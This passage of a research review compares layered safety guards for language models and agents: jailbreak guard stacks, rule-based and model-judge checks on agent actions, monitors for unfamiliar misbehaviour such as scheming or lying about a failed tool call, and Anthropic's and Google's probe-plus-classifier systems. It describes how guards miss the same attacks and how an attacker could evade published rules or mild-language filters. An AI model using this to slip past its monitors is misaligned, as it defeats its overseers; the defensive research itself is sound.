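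Even so, the six weaker layers added many false refusals and no clear protection beyond Llama Guard's. Llama Guard alone let through 3% of the long search's attempts and refused 26% of the harmless counterparts. Adding the other six layers lowered the bypass rate to 2.3%, a difference too small to distinguish from chance, and raised false refusals to 83%. Removing Llama Guard from the full stack lowered false refusals by only one percentage point and raised the bypass rate to 57%.

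### Grading errors and stronger safeguards

All the success rates depend on an automated grader's judgment of what counts as a harmful answer. A second grader from another developer agreed with the first on 78% to 87% of sampled answers in the main experiment. The first grader refused to judge 240 of about 8,000 answers, probably because it is itself a model with safety training. Alotaibi and Ahmed used the second grader's verdicts for those answers, because counting them as failed attacks would have lowered the long search's success rates by seven to nine percentage points for most layers.

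One of the researchers also labelled 618 answers without seeing the grader's verdicts. The researcher and the grader agreed on 79% of a small sample of answers where the grader had given the same verdict all five times, but on only 56% of those where its verdicts had been split. The researcher labelled more answers harmful than the grader did, so the true success rates may be somewhat higher than the published ones. Using the human labels where they existed lowered the control value from 0.620 to 0.594, and all 15 pairs were still below it.

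Errors of this size cannot explain the difference between 74% and 3%, but they could account for small differences among the weaker layers. Averaging the scores of several graders may not fix the errors. *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) found that many automated graders perform close to random guessing on answers from some models under attack, and that averaging their scores did not clearly align them with human assessments.

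When Alotaibi and Ahmed tested Llama-2, the long search succeeded on only about 15% of requests against the unprotected model, which left few successes to compare. The three control values were 0.504, 0.237 and 0.171, too far apart to serve as a baseline. After two runs, the researchers had only the first value, and no pair of layers exceeded it. They would have reported that Llama-2 confirmed the Vicuna result if the third run had not added the two lower values.

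The seven-layer stack around Llama-2 let through none of 300 attempts, but it refused all 500 harmless requests in the two test sets. Without Llama Guard, the stack let through 6.3% of attempts, compared with 1.3% predicted from testing each layer separately and 5.3% for its best single layer. The prediction was again too low, and the extra layers again gave no measurable benefit over the best one.

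The method therefore works best on safeguards that fail often, the ones developers would least want to deploy. The study covers only single-turn attacks on two small models from 2023, and Alotaibi and Ahmed do not claim that the results hold for the largest models or for commercial stacks. Measuring φ on those systems would be much harder. If each layer missed one attempt in a thousand, 300 attempts would probably produce no shared failures, whether their failures were independent or fairly strongly correlated.

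## Pattern-matching rules and language-model judges checking agents' actions

Most of the safeguards that Alotaibi and Ahmed put around Vicuna stopped very little. Yang measured shared failures among stronger guards that check AI agents' actions. An agent is a language model that acts through tools, for example by running commands or changing files. One bad command can delete a company's database, so developers put guards between the agent and its tools. Yang wanted to know whether guards miss different actions if they use different mechanisms or come from different vendors.

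### The actions and the guards

Yang used 1,119 written test actions, each labelled allow, warn or block. Misses are counted out of the 560 actions labelled block, and false alarms out of the 379 labelled allow. Yang assumes an attacker already controls the agent, so the agent's own refusals don't count as a layer and the joint bypass rate covers only the guards.

One guard is a set of 174 rules, each a search pattern that looks for particular text in the action. The rules come from AgentTrust, a system that Yang also developed, and their relation to the three collections of test actions matters for the results:

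| Collection | Actions to block | How it relates to the rules | Rules' miss rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Internal | 129 | The developers tuned the rules on it | 6.2% |
| Independent | 344 | The developers wrote it later, and added rules when it exposed gaps | 6.1% |
| External | 87 | It covers cloud systems and similar areas that the rules do not target | 52.9% |

The other four guards are chat models acting as judges: OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5, Claude Sonnet 5 and Claude Opus 5. Each judge read the proposed action and gave a verdict. Yang hid the human-written description of each action from the judges because 126 of the 560 descriptions contained a word that revealed the answer.

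Guards could also return "review", which refers the action to a human. A referral stops the harm only if someone is available to review it, so Yang scored every result twice, counting referrals as catches in the primary scoring and as misses in the strict scoring.

The choice of scoring matters most for GPT-5.5, which referred 47 of the 560 actions, while no other guard referred more than 17. Its miss rate is 1.4% under the primary scoring and 9.8% under the strict one. Someone comparing the judges under the primary scoring would conclude that GPT-5.5 is much the best, even for a system with no human reviewer to handle its referrals.

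### Multiplication-equivalent layers

To express how much a stack gains from its extra guards, Yang defines a number of "multiplication-equivalent layers":

n = ln(joint miss rate) / ln(g)

Here g is the geometric mean of the guards' separate miss rates. If n independent guards each missed a share g of harmful actions, they would all miss a given harmful action with probability gⁿ. The formula solves for n, the number of such guards that would produce the observed joint miss rate. Two guards that fail independently score 2, and two that fail together less often than chance would predict score more than 2.

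Haiku and Opus are the two judges that each missed 10.5% of the actions under the primary scoring (59 of 560) and together missed 5.2% (29), so g is 0.1054:

n = ln(0.0518) / ln(0.1054) = −2.961 / −2.250 = 1.32

The rules missed 75 actions, or 13.4%. For the rules and Opus, g is √(0.1339 × 0.1054), or 0.1188. The two guards missed only seven of the same actions, or 1.3%, when independence predicts about eight:

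n = ln(0.0125) / ln(0.1188) = −4.382 / −2.130 = 2.06

The lowest possible score for a pair of guards is ln(the lower miss rate) / ln(g), which can be above 1. A pair gets this score when the weaker guard misses everything the better one misses, so that their joint miss rate equals the better guard's own rate. The minimum is exactly 1 for Haiku and Opus, which have equal miss rates, and 1.06 for the rules and Opus.

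The floor rises steeply when one guard is much worse than the other. When Yang paired the crude list of 50 patterns with the judges, the floors were at least 1.83, so the scores above 1.9 give almost no information about whether the guards were independent. Like φ, the measure doesn't reflect how good the guards are, so two independent guards that each miss half of all harmful actions score a perfect 2.

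### Rules beside a judge

Under the strict scoring, any two judges were worth 1.22 to 1.44 layers, and the rules with any one judge were worth 1.86 to 2.09:

| Stack (strict scoring) | Equivalent layers | Floor | Actions that every guard missed, of 560 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opus and Sonnet | 1.22 | 1.15 | 53 |
| Haiku and Opus | 1.32 | 1.05 | 35 |
| GPT-5.5 and Sonnet | 1.44 | 1.17 | 32 |
| Three Claude judges | 1.46 | 1.13 | 32 |
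| All four judges | 1.65 | 1.13 | 19 |
| Rules and Haiku | 1.86 | 1.01 | 14 |
| Rules and GPT-5.5 | 1.88 | 1.08 | 10 |
| Rules and Sonnet | 2.03 | 1.09 | 14 |
| Rules and Opus | 2.09 | 1.06 | 7 |

The median φ was 0.43 for pairs of judges and 0.01 for the rules paired with a judge. The rules combined with any single judge also let through fewer actions than all four judges combined. But if referrals count as catches, the four judges together missed five actions, fewer than the rules missed with any of the Claude judges.

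A likely reason for the difference is that rules and judges are good at different things. Yang's later report on the rule system, *AgentTrust: A Self-Improving Trust Layer* (2026), found that the rules do well on threats with a fixed signature but stall on those that depend on intent. For example, a command that wipes a disk contains recognisable text, but a change that gives a cloud account too many permissions can look like routine administration.

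Adding a judge to the rules increased false alarms in the original report, *AgentTrust: Runtime Safety Evaluation* (2026). On the independent collection, the judge cut the miss rate from 6.4% to 0.3% but raised false alarms from 2.1% to 4.8%. On the internal collection, false alarms rose from 2.3% to 9.0%. In the later report, the judge could escalate an action only when it was confident. Misses on the independent collection then fell from 6.1% to 0.9% with no increase in false alarms, so this version gave up a little protection to avoid the extra false alarms.

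### Judges from other vendors

Three of the four judges are Claude models from Anthropic and the fourth is GPT-5.5, so comparing pairs with and without GPT-5.5 shows whether a second vendor helps. Under the primary scoring, pairs with GPT-5.5 were equivalent to 1.40 to 1.57 layers, compared with 1.21 to 1.32 for pairs of Claude judges. About half of this gap disappeared under the strict scoring. The rest is hard to interpret because nobody recorded the model version, date or settings for the GPT-5.5 verdicts.

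Yang then added a judge from DeepSeek, a Chinese developer, kept a full record of every call, and tested the judge on the independent and external collections. Under the strict scoring, pairing it with each of the other four judges gave the equivalent of 1.26 to 1.34 layers, about the same as pairing two Claude judges. GPT-5.5 and DeepSeek, the pair with the least in common, gave 1.26. Pairing DeepSeek with the pattern-matching rules gave 1.83.

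Research on judges outside safety also finds that changing vendor isn't enough to make judges' errors independent. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, studied ten language-model judges whose errors had an average correlation of 0.21. At that correlation, the ten judges carry about as much information as 3.5 independent ones. The dependence was stronger among the most accurate judges, including those from different providers.

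Yang's records also show that a developer may not know which models are in the stack. Yang requested Opus 5 for all 112 batches, but the older Opus 4.8 answered 50 of them. In 36 of those 50, the only sign of the substitution was the model name logged with each call. The substitution affected 79% of the harmful actions in the external collection and 32% of those in the internal one, so it could have distorted comparisons between the two.

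To check that the main result did not depend on this, Yang collected the Claude verdicts again with fixed versions. Individual judges behaved quite differently. Sonnet 5 had missed 95 harmful actions and raised four false alarms, whereas Sonnet 4.6 missed 21 and raised 76. But the pattern across pairs barely changed. Pairs of judges were worth 1.20 to 1.37 layers, and the rules with a judge were worth 1.88 to 2.18.

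It is unclear why the judges miss so many of the same actions. Variation in difficulty, which Eckhardt and Lee used to explain coincident software failures, accounts for 32% to 62% of the excess shared misses, depending on the scoring and on which other guards Yang used to measure difficulty. Yang also tested disguises such as encoded commands and found that two judges failed together less often on disguised actions than on undisguised ones. The disguises came from the test authors and nobody had refined them against the judges, so a deliberate attacker might do better.

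### More accurate rules that added no protection

Developers usually measure a guard alone, which Yang shows can be misleading. For each of the four possible trios of judges, Yang counted the harmful actions that all three missed but an added guard caught, then summed the counts. Under the strict scoring, the total was 86 when the added guard was the rules and 22 when it was the fourth judge, although the two kinds of guard had similar miss rates. Under the primary scoring, the totals were closer, at 31 and 21.

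Yang then added a pack of rules for cloud systems. This lowered the rules' own miss rate from 13.9% to 11.1% under the strict scoring, which would look like a clear improvement in a normal evaluation, but the total of 86 did not change. On the external collection, the pack caught 15 actions that the old rules had missed, but each of the four judges had already caught all 15.

The pack even made the rules look less diverse. On the external collection, the score for the rules with Haiku fell from 1.76 layers to 1.56, though the pair missed the same seven actions before and after. The score fell because the pack lowered g, the average of the separate miss rates. Since this measure can get worse with no loss of protection, it makes sense to report the joint miss rate beside it.

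By contrast, the crude list of 50 patterns added nine cases to those the trios caught, despite its very high miss rate. Yang warns against concluding that extra rules are always redundant, since the evidence comes from one rule pack and fewer than 20 newly caught actions. The result does suggest writing new rules for actions the judges miss, rather than for actions the old rules miss.

### Unfamiliar actions and informed attackers

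On the external collection, the rules missed 46 of the 87 harmful actions, so even if their failures were fully independent of a judge's, they would stop only about half of the harmful actions the judge let through. Which stacks look best therefore depends on the collection. Yang compared pairs of judges with pairs that included the rules. Under the strict scoring, the pairs with the rules did significantly better in all 12 comparisons on the independent collection, but in only one on the external collection.

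The actions that Yang's team wrote may also flatter the rules. Yang therefore ran the rules and three Claude judges on RedCode-Exec, a set of risky command-line snippets from another research team. Every guard missed most of the 558 snippets that all of them judged. To compare pairs with different floors, Yang rescaled the scores so that 0 means complete overlap and 1 means independence:

| | Rules and a judge | Two judges |
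|---|---|---|
| Yang's three collections | 0.86 to 1.10 | 0.08 to 0.33 |
| RedCode-Exec | 0.43 to 0.49 | 0.11 to 0.19 |

The rules still overlapped less with the judges than the judges did with each other, but they were only about halfway to independence.

The near-zero correlation on Yang's own data may partly come from pooling the three collections. The rules did worst on the external collection, while Opus and Sonnet missed few of its actions, which lowers the pooled correlation. Yang also calculated odds ratios, which divide the odds that one guard misses an action the other missed by the odds that it misses an action the other caught, so 1 means independence. For the rules paired with each of the four judges, the odds ratios were 0.7 to 2.2 on the pooled data and 1.7 to 4.0 after adjusting for collection. The adjusted ratios are not statistically significant, but they are at least as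 consistent with a moderate positive association as with none.

Yang also tested formally for independence but could not establish it. To pass, a pair's odds ratio had to be reliably between 0.5 and 2, and none of the four pairs passed. Three had too few shared misses to pass even if the true ratio were exactly 1. All four passed a looser test, which required φ to be reliably below 0.3. Yang rejected that test because GPT-5.5 with Sonnet also passed it, even though their failures were clearly associated. The data therefore show no detectable correlation between the rules' misses and the judges' misses, which is a weaker finding than independence.

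Nobody adapted attacks to these guards either. This matters especially for the fixed rules, because Yang has published them and an attacker can check an action against all 174 patterns before trying it. If the attacker always avoids the patterns, the joint bypass rate rises to the judge's own miss rate. For the rules with Opus, it would rise from 1.3% to at least 10.5%, even if the attacker did nothing to fool Opus. The rules would still be useful against careless attackers and agents that make dangerous mistakes without trying to hide them.

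### Between fixed patterns and chat models

Yang compared only two mechanisms, which are about as different as text-reading guards can be, and did not test the smaller trained classifiers that developers also use. Some evidence about these classifiers comes from other kinds of text classification. *Replicability, Reproducibility, and Robustness in Political and Social Science Research* (2026) compared chat-style models with RoBERTa, an older and smaller type of model, on labelling political texts. The chat-style models were more likely to mislabel the same documents as each other than the same documents as RoBERTa. In one dataset, the overlap was greatest between copies of one model with different prompts, so rewording a judge's instructions is probably a poor way to create an independent second check. RoBERTa had also been trained on the task itself, so its different errors may not come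 from its architecture.

*Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) found much less benefit from changing the mechanism. It tested decision models, an alternative to language-model judges for grading work against a rubric. The decision models were cheaper and faster, but their errors correlated with those of language models. This was true of products from two vendors that use different base models.

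Guards with different designs may share a weakness because they learned to recognise harm in similar ways. *Harm Is Behavioural, Moderation Is Lexical* (2026) reports that five different moderation systems, including two recent multilingual guard models, all judge harm by the form of a message instead of the behaviour in it. An attacker might get past several such systems at once by describing something harmful in mild language. *Send a SCOUT First* (2026) found more variety among detectors of prompt injection (instructions that an attacker hides in material an agent reads). Different detectors failed on different kinds of input, but their misses were still concentrated in one category of well-hidden attacks.

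A more promising approach is to have the second guard check for something different from the first. In *Benchmarking and Improving Monitors for Out-Of-Distribution Alignment Failure in LLMs*, Feng, Srivastava and colleagues (2026) trained guards to recognise unsafe conversations, then tested them on seven kinds of AI misbehaviour absent from the training data, such as lying about a failed tool call. They added two detectors for unusual conversations. One measures how improbable the text is, and the other measures how far the guard's internal state is from its state on familiar safe conversations.

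When thresholds were set so that each system flagged 1% of familiar safe conversations, the guard alone caught 38.8% of the misbehaviour on average, and the guard with both detectors caught 45.7%. On jailbreaks, adding the detectors raised the catch rate from 46.3% to 70.0%. Matching the false alarm rates makes this comparison fairer than most, because the combined system can't score higher just by blocking more. A small guard with one or both detectors also did at least as well as a guard 20 times larger without them.

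The combined system can also flag harmless conversations because they are unusual. It flagged 97.8% of safe conversations in Swahili, while the guard alone flagged none. Giving one of the detectors 20 safe Swahili examples cut the rate from 98.4% to 7.6% in a system with the guard and that detector, with no loss in detection of the misbehaviour. But a developer can do this only for groups of users it has thought of, and everyone else may face refusals because their requests are rare.

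### Guards trained on different data

Two guards can also use the same mechanism but learn from different examples. *Consensus Sampling for Safer Generative AI* (2025) states the common intuition that models trained by different groups or methods are more likely to fail independently, but does not test it. No study from 2025 or 2026 appears to isolate the effect of training data on which attacks published guards miss in common.

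This is difficult to do with existing products because guards from different developers usually differ in both base model and training data, so either could explain why they miss different requests. *ExpGuard* (2026) lists the models behind published guards, including two that would allow a cleaner comparison of base models. Both are classifiers from HarmBench, a framework for testing attacks and defences, but one is based on Llama and the other on Mistral.

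Benchmarks also tend not to report how often two guards miss the same prompt. *Poly-Guard* (2025) scores 19 guards individually, and this overlap can't be calculated from those scores. *RAG-Safety-Bench* (2026) compares guards directly and reports agreement of 0.66 between Llama Guard and WildGuard, despite their different developers and base models, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is complete agreement. But two accurate guards will often agree because both are right, so this score does not show whether they make the same errors.

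Training data can change what the same architecture recognises. *To Jev or Not?* (2026) trained the same small model, DistilBERT, on different collections of hate speech and tested each version on HateCheck, a set of texts written to expose weaknesses in classifiers. On a scale where 1 is perfect, one version scored 0.845 and another 0.273. The two must have made different errors on many texts, but mostly because one was bad at the task.

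Guards that start from the same capable model may differ less. *ThinkGuard* (2025) says that Aegis Guard, a further-trained version of Llama Guard, behaves much like the original. *Safety Through Reasoning* (2025) found that a guard trained on 500 examples performed within 3% of one trained on the full dataset. Much of a guard's judgment may therefore come from its base model, in which case training guards on different safety examples would add little diversity. However, neither study measured how often guards miss the same attacks.

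The closest thing to a controlled test is another experiment by Feng and colleagues, who trained five guards from one base model on the same data and used the highest of the five scores. At the same false alarm rate, the five together caught 37.1% of the unfamiliar misbehaviour, slightly less than the 38.8% a single guard caught. The extra guards didn't help because their outputs were too correlated.

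They then trained seven guards from that base model, each with one of the seven kinds of misbehaviour added to the original data. For each kind, they counted how much the six guards not trained on it caught between them. On jailbreaks, the best of the six caught 59.9% and all six together caught 68.6%, so training on different data made some of the misses differ. But 31.4% of the jailbreaks got past all six, compared with the 1.3% expected if the guards had failed independently. By Yang's measure, the six guards were equivalent to about 1.6 layers, with a floor of 1.25.

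That gain could come with more false alarms, because each guard flagged 1% of safe conversations and the six together could flag up to 6%. Letting the original guard flag 2% of safe conversations instead of 1% raised its average detection from 38.8% to 44.1%, compared with 47.0% for the six guards.

Feng and colleagues also trained a single guard on all this data, each time leaving out the kind of misbehaviour they were testing. For the same base model, the single guard caught 51.8% on average, with false alarms still at 1%. It did worse than the six separate guards on jailbreaks, where it caught 61.2%, but better on scheming, where it caught 81.6% and they caught 58.4%. The single guard had the higher average for four of six base models, and the separate guards led by no more than about two percentage points for the other two. These tests used fixed conversations, so several guards might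 still be harder for an adaptive attacker to beat. On this evidence, though, a developer with varied training data would do better to train one guard on all of it than to divide it among several.

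## Anthropic's activation probe and text classifier

Feng and colleagues combined five guards with the same base model and training data, and the five did no better than one. Designers can also get different errors by keeping the training data the same and giving each guard a different input. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes a system at Anthropic that does this by pairing an activation probe with a text classifier. Anthropic also paid people to attack the combined system, so the evidence isn't limited to fixed test sets.

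### Two text classifiers become one

The system's predecessor used only text classifiers, one to judge prompts and the other to judge answers. In *Constitutional Classifiers*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025) trained both on examples generated from a "constitution", a written list of permitted and forbidden kinds of content. A language model wrote example prompts and answers for each kind, which were then translated, paraphrased or disguised.

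Anthropic invited 405 people to attack an early version. In more than 3,000 hours, nobody got detailed answers to all ten target questions, but this version refused many more requests than later ones. The low refusal figures Anthropic published for the first generation come from a later version, which the company tested with automated attacks.

Further testing showed that judging prompts and answers separately can miss harm that is visible only when the two are read together. Cunningham and colleagues therefore replaced the separate prompt and answer classifiers with a single "exchange classifier". It reads the prompt, then checks the answer in small batches as the model writes it, taking the prompt into account.

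Anthropic compared the designs by counting high-risk vulnerabilities, meaning attacks that get answers to at least six of eight target questions, each with at least half the detail an unguarded model would give. Attackers found 13 in 695,000 queries against the old pair of classifiers and 2 in 226,000 against the exchange classifier. The exchange classifier needed 50% more computation than the old pair.

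The vulnerability rate halved, but this is based on very few events. If the two systems were equally easy to break, a result at least this favourable to the new one would occur about a quarter of the time. Still, in this test, one guard that saw the whole exchange did at least as well as two guards that each saw half of it.

### How the probe scores an exchange

The probe works on tokens, the words and word fragments that a language model processes one at a time. For each token, every layer of the protected model's network produces a list of numbers, its activations. The probe turns these into a score in three steps:

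1. It joins the activations from all the layers into one long list, ψₜ, where t is the token's position.
2. It multiplies each number by a learned weight and adds up the results: zₜ = w·ψₜ + b. A higher score means that the exchange looks more harmful.
3. It averages the scores of the latest 16 tokens, so that one odd word cannot trigger an alarm. Call this average z̄ₜ.

The system uses the 16-token average in training. In deployment, it keeps a running average that gives more weight to recent tokens, because this requires storing only one number.

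Training the probe is harder than running it because each training label covers a whole exchange, and harm may begin late in the exchange. For example, two exchanges might open with the same innocent chemistry question before one turns to weapons. Weighting every token equally in training would push the probe to rate the shared opening as 50% likely to be harmful.

Cunningham and colleagues avoid this by weighting the error at each position according to how suspicious the probe already finds it:

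loss = Σₜ wₜ · error(label, z̄ₜ), with wₜ = exp(z̄ₜ) / Σₛ exp(z̄ₛ)

The error term is cross-entropy, the usual penalty for a wrong probability. If the averaged scores at three positions are −2, 0 and 3, the third gets about 95% of the weight and the first less than 1%. Training therefore barely penalises the probe for giving a low score to the harmless opening of an exchange labelled harmful. It heavily penalises a high score anywhere in a harmless exchange, which suits a system where one alarm cuts off the answer.

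On a fixed set of jailbreaks, the probe did worse without the averaging, without the weighting, or with fewer layers. About 1.4% of these attacks succeeded against the full probe. It did nearly as well as a text classifier built on Claude Haiku 4.5, one of Anthropic's smaller models, and better than a text classifier about a third of that size.

The probe also needs far less computation than either. By the paper's estimate, a probe on a model with 27 billion parameters needs about 377,000 arithmetic operations per token, while a separate classifier with 4 billion parameters needs about 8 billion. However, the probe flagged more harmless scientific requests.

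### Escalation and the combined score

In the final system, the probe checks every exchange. If its score stays below a first threshold, the user gets the answer and no other guard looks at it. If the score goes above the threshold, the system passes the exchange to a text classifier built on Haiku 4.5 and combines the two scores:

final score = 0.55 × probe + 0.45 × classifier

The system refuses if the final score is too high. The probe and classifier scores are both on a scale where zero means even odds that the exchange is harmful. Suppose the system refuses when the final score is above zero. If the probe gives 3 and the classifier gives −2, the final score is 0.75 and the system refuses. If the classifier gives −4 instead, the final score is −0.15 and the system allows the answer.

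Under a veto rule, the probe's alarm alone would have triggered a refusal in both cases. With a combined score, a confident but wrong score from one guard can cancel the other's correct alarm. But the system can dismiss a false alarm from one guard, and it can refuse an exchange that both guards score as only moderately suspicious. Combined scores also make refusals harder to explain, since often neither guard would be solely responsible. A developer would need to log both scores to answer a user's complaint.

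The escalation step affects misses differently from the combined score, because a harmful exchange that the probe fails to escalate gets through even if the classifier would have caught it. If the probe failed to escalate 2% of harmful exchanges, the guards' joint miss rate would be at least 2%, even with a perfect classifier. At this step, it is therefore better for the two guards to catch and miss the same harmful exchanges.

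Disagreement between the probe and the classifier is useful on harmless exchanges, because the probe can let through a request that the classifier would have wrongly refused. An earlier Anthropic study from 2025, *Cost-Effective Constitutional Classifiers via Representation Re-use*, found signs of this. Cunningham, Peng and colleagues put first stages that needed less compute in front of their strongest classifier, without combining scores. This sometimes worked slightly better than the strongest classifier alone. The researchers think the stages' errors were uncorrelated, so the first stage removed many more false alarms than correct ones.

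They also warned that the improvement might disappear under attack, because a prompt that the weak first stage wrongly scores as safe with high confidence never reaches the stronger guard. Anthropic's later system reduces this danger by setting a low threshold for escalation, which is practical because escalating a harmless exchange only uses some extra computation.

### Different errors on 7,000 exchanges

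Cunningham and colleagues tested whether the probe and the text classifier make different errors on about 7,000 exchanges in which people had tried to get information about weapons of mass destruction. The test excluded everyone whose exchanges were used in training. It compared the probe, which read Claude Sonnet 4's activations, with the Haiku-based classifier and the smaller text classifier. Each guard or combination was set to refuse 0.1% of the conversations in WildChat, a public collection of chatbot exchanges.

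The probe's scores correlated less with the Haiku-based classifier's scores than the two text classifiers' scores did with each other. Combining the probe with the Haiku-based classifier gave the lowest attack success rate, well below either alone. Combining the two text classifiers helped only a little, although that pair costs more to run.

Unlike the first-generation figures, this comparison tests two kinds of pair at the same refusal rate. All three guards were trained on the same distribution of examples, so different training data cannot explain the result. The probe was also trained on labels from another text classifier, which should have made it more like the text classifiers.

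However, the second classifiers in the two pairs differed in strength as well as in type. The probe was nearly as good as the Haiku-based classifier, and the smaller text classifier was worse. Adding a stronger classifier should help more than adding a weaker one, even if both are equally different from the first. A fairer comparison would add a second text classifier as good as the probe.

Another possible explanation is that the probe draws on Sonnet 4, a larger model than the text classifier's Haiku. In the 2025 study, Cunningham, Peng and colleagues made a classifier by retraining only the last layer of a large model, and it did nearly as well as one made by retraining the whole model. They suggested that the larger base model had made the classifier better at recognising unfamiliar attacks. A text classifier built on a separate copy of Sonnet 4 might therefore add as much as the probe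 does, though it would need far more computation.

The published correlation also differs from the miss correlation φ because it is a rank correlation, which compares how two guards order all the exchanges from least to most suspicious. If the probe's 1.4% is a share of all 7,000 exchanges, the probe missed about 100. Two guards could order the other 6,900 quite differently and still miss the same 100. The combination's lower attack success rate is better evidence that the two guards' misses differ, because it measures misses directly.

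For each pair, the researchers chose the weighting with the lowest attack success rate on the same exchanges they used to report the result. This makes every combination look better than it is, but probably not by much, since equal weights did almost as well for the probe and the Haiku-based classifier.

A more serious limitation is that the test used a fixed set of attacks. The attackers who wrote them were probably facing text classifiers, because the earlier systems in Anthropic's bounty programme had no probe. Attackers keep the wordings that work, so the set may contain many attacks that exploit text classifiers' weaknesses and none designed for the probe. The probe could therefore appear to complement the text classifier on these attacks even if an attacker facing both could learn to beat both.

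### Production figures

Anthropic then ran the full system on real traffic to Claude Sonnet 4.5 throughout December 2025 in "shadow" mode, scoring exchanges without acting on the scores. The probe escalated about 5.5% of traffic, and the system would have refused 0.05%. The table compares this system with the three earlier ones. The ranges are 95% confidence intervals calculated from the published counts.

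| System | Protected model | High-risk vulnerabilities | Per thousand queries | Relative computation | Traffic refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Input and output classifiers | Sonnet 3.7 | 13 in 695,000 | 0.019 (0.010 to 0.032) | 100 | 0.073% |
| Exchange classifier | Opus 4 | 2 in 226,000 | 0.009 (0.001 to 0.032) | 150 | 0.038% |
| Cascade of two text classifiers | Opus 4 | 5 in 569,000 | 0.009 (0.003 to 0.021) | 27.8 | 0.036% |
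| Probe and text classifier | Sonnet 4.5 | 1 in 198,000 | 0.005 (0.0001 to 0.028) | 3.5 | 0.050% |

The final system needs about 40 times less computation than the exchange classifier. A factor of 5.4 came from the cascade of two text classifiers, mainly because its second stage used a newer and more efficient model. The remaining factor of eight came with the probe.

In the cascade of two text classifiers, the first stage used about 77% of the computation because it had to read everything. Replacing it with a probe that needs almost no computation reduces the cascade's relative computation from 27.8 to about 6.4. Escalating 5.5% of traffic instead of roughly 10% reduces it further to about 3.5, which matches the published figure. Anthropic puts the total at roughly 1% of the computation needed to run Claude Opus 4.

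The refusal figures are less favourable to the probe than Anthropic's summary suggests. The company describes the 0.05% refusal rate of the system with the probe as an 87% drop from the first generation's 0.38%. But when Cunningham and colleagues rebuilt the first-generation design for their comparison, it refused only 0.073% of traffic. The system with the probe also refused about 40% more traffic than the cascade of two text classifiers it replaced, which refused 0.036%.

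Some of those requests may have been harmful, and the systems ran on different traffic, so the figures are only a rough guide to false refusals. But they show that the last two systems were not compared at equal strictness. A system that refuses more should be somewhat harder to break, whether or not its guards make different errors.

### One vulnerability in 198,000 attempts

In about 1,700 hours of attempts, attackers found one high-risk vulnerability in the system with the probe. No attack got all eight questions answered with half the detail an unguarded model would give. These are the best results of the four systems, and unlike the results from the 7,000 saved exchanges, they come from attackers who could adapt to the guards.

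A rate based on one event is very uncertain, though. The true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 0.0001 to 0.028 per thousand queries, which overlaps most of the range for the original pair of classifiers. If the two systems were equally easy to break, the newer one would still do this well about 15% of the time.

The comparison most relevant to the probe is with the cascade of two text classifiers, where attackers found five vulnerabilities in 569,000 queries. If adding the probe had changed nothing, a result at least as good as the one vulnerability found in 198,000 queries would still happen about half the time. Anthropic would need about 8 million queries against each system to have an 80% chance of detecting a real difference of the size observed. Even that figure assumes every query is an independent trial, but one attacker may send thousands of variations on a single idea.

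The evidence for reading prompts and answers together is better. The three newer systems all do this, and attackers found eight vulnerabilities in a combined 993,000 queries to them. If these systems were as easy to break as the original pair, attackers would find eight or fewer only about 4% of the time. This pooled comparison is more informative than any of the separate ones, but it isn't rigorous, because it combines different systems and was chosen after seeing the results.

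The protected models also differed between the tests, and a newer model may refuse more on its own. Cunningham and colleagues think this matters little, because earlier work at Anthropic found that the whole system's robustness depends mostly on the classifiers.

Anthropic also changed the terms of the bounty programme before the last two tests. It replaced four of the eight questions, raised the top reward to $35,000, and gave attackers sample questions with the marking criteria. These changes should have made attacks easier to find. But Anthropic also cut the rewards for attacks that answered fewer questions, which may have discouraged people from reporting some that would have counted as high-risk. It also stopped charging queries against attackers' credits, which may have encouraged more casual queries and so lowered the rate per thousand queries. The overall effect is unclear, though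 the last two systems faced similar terms.

The discovery times are no more decisive. The single vulnerability took 30 hours to find, which Cunningham and colleagues report as the longest minimum time for any system. But comparing minimum times favors a system with only one vulnerability, because at least one of 13 is likely to have been found quickly.

The bounty programme did not include every capable attacker either. None of its participants found an attack that got detailed answers to all eight questions past the cascade of two text classifiers, but outside experts did, using automated tools and considerable effort.

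### Google's probes for Gemini

Google DeepMind has also paired probes with a text-reading model. In *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) tried to detect prompts that seek help with cyberattacks. Their probe reads one middle layer of Gemini 2.5 Flash. It allows prompts with very low scores, blocks those with very high scores, and sends the rest to a language model prompted to classify them. Unlike Anthropic's probe, it can block a prompt on its own, and the language model alone decides the uncertain cases.

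With Gemini 2.5 Flash as the second stage, the pair had a lower error than Flash alone at about a fiftieth of the cost. Flash processed only about 8% of the prompts. But the confidence intervals for most settings overlap, and the researchers chose the best settings using the test data.

The error measure also counts a false alarm on ordinary traffic ten times as heavily as a missed attack. This weighting is sensible for a product where attacks are rare, but the pair's lower error could come entirely from fewer false alarms, so it does not show that the joint bypass rate fell.

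The separate results are more informative about whether the two guards have different weaknesses:

| Test set | Flash reading the text | Google's chosen probe |
|---|---|---|
| Short attacks missed | 8.6% | 8.6% |
| Attacks within very long prompts missed | 6.1% | 3.0% |
| Attacks spread over several turns missed | 13.5% | 26.3% |
| Known jailbreaks missed | 8.7% | 2.4% |
| Attacks rewritten by another model missed | 20.7% | 42.5% |
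| Harmless security questions flagged | 14.1% | 6.7% |

The probe did better on known jailbreaks and very long prompts, and Flash did better on conversations that gradually turned harmful. The two guards therefore resemble the complementary intrusion detectors that Littlewood and Strigini recommended combining. If either guard could refuse a request on its own, the pair's miss rate for each type of attack would be no higher than the better guard's, but the pair would flag at least 14.1% of the harmless security questions.

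*When Benchmarks Lie* (2026) found a similar split. At false alarm rates of 3% to 4%, a probe caught 30.6 percentage points more jailbreaks than a production text guard. But the text guard caught 97.4% of plainly harmful conversational requests, compared with 64.7% for the probe.

Kramár and colleagues also found that probes can fail badly on long inputs. Their long prompts averaged more than 900,000 tokens, mostly harmless computer code. A simple probe that averaged its scores over the whole prompt missed 99.1% of the attacks, because the many harmless tokens outweighed the few suspicious ones. The probe they chose uses the most suspicious short stretch instead. Anthropic's probe also works with short stretches, but Cunningham and colleagues cut their 7,000 exchanges to at most 20,000 tokens, so their finding about different errors may not hold for very long exchanges.

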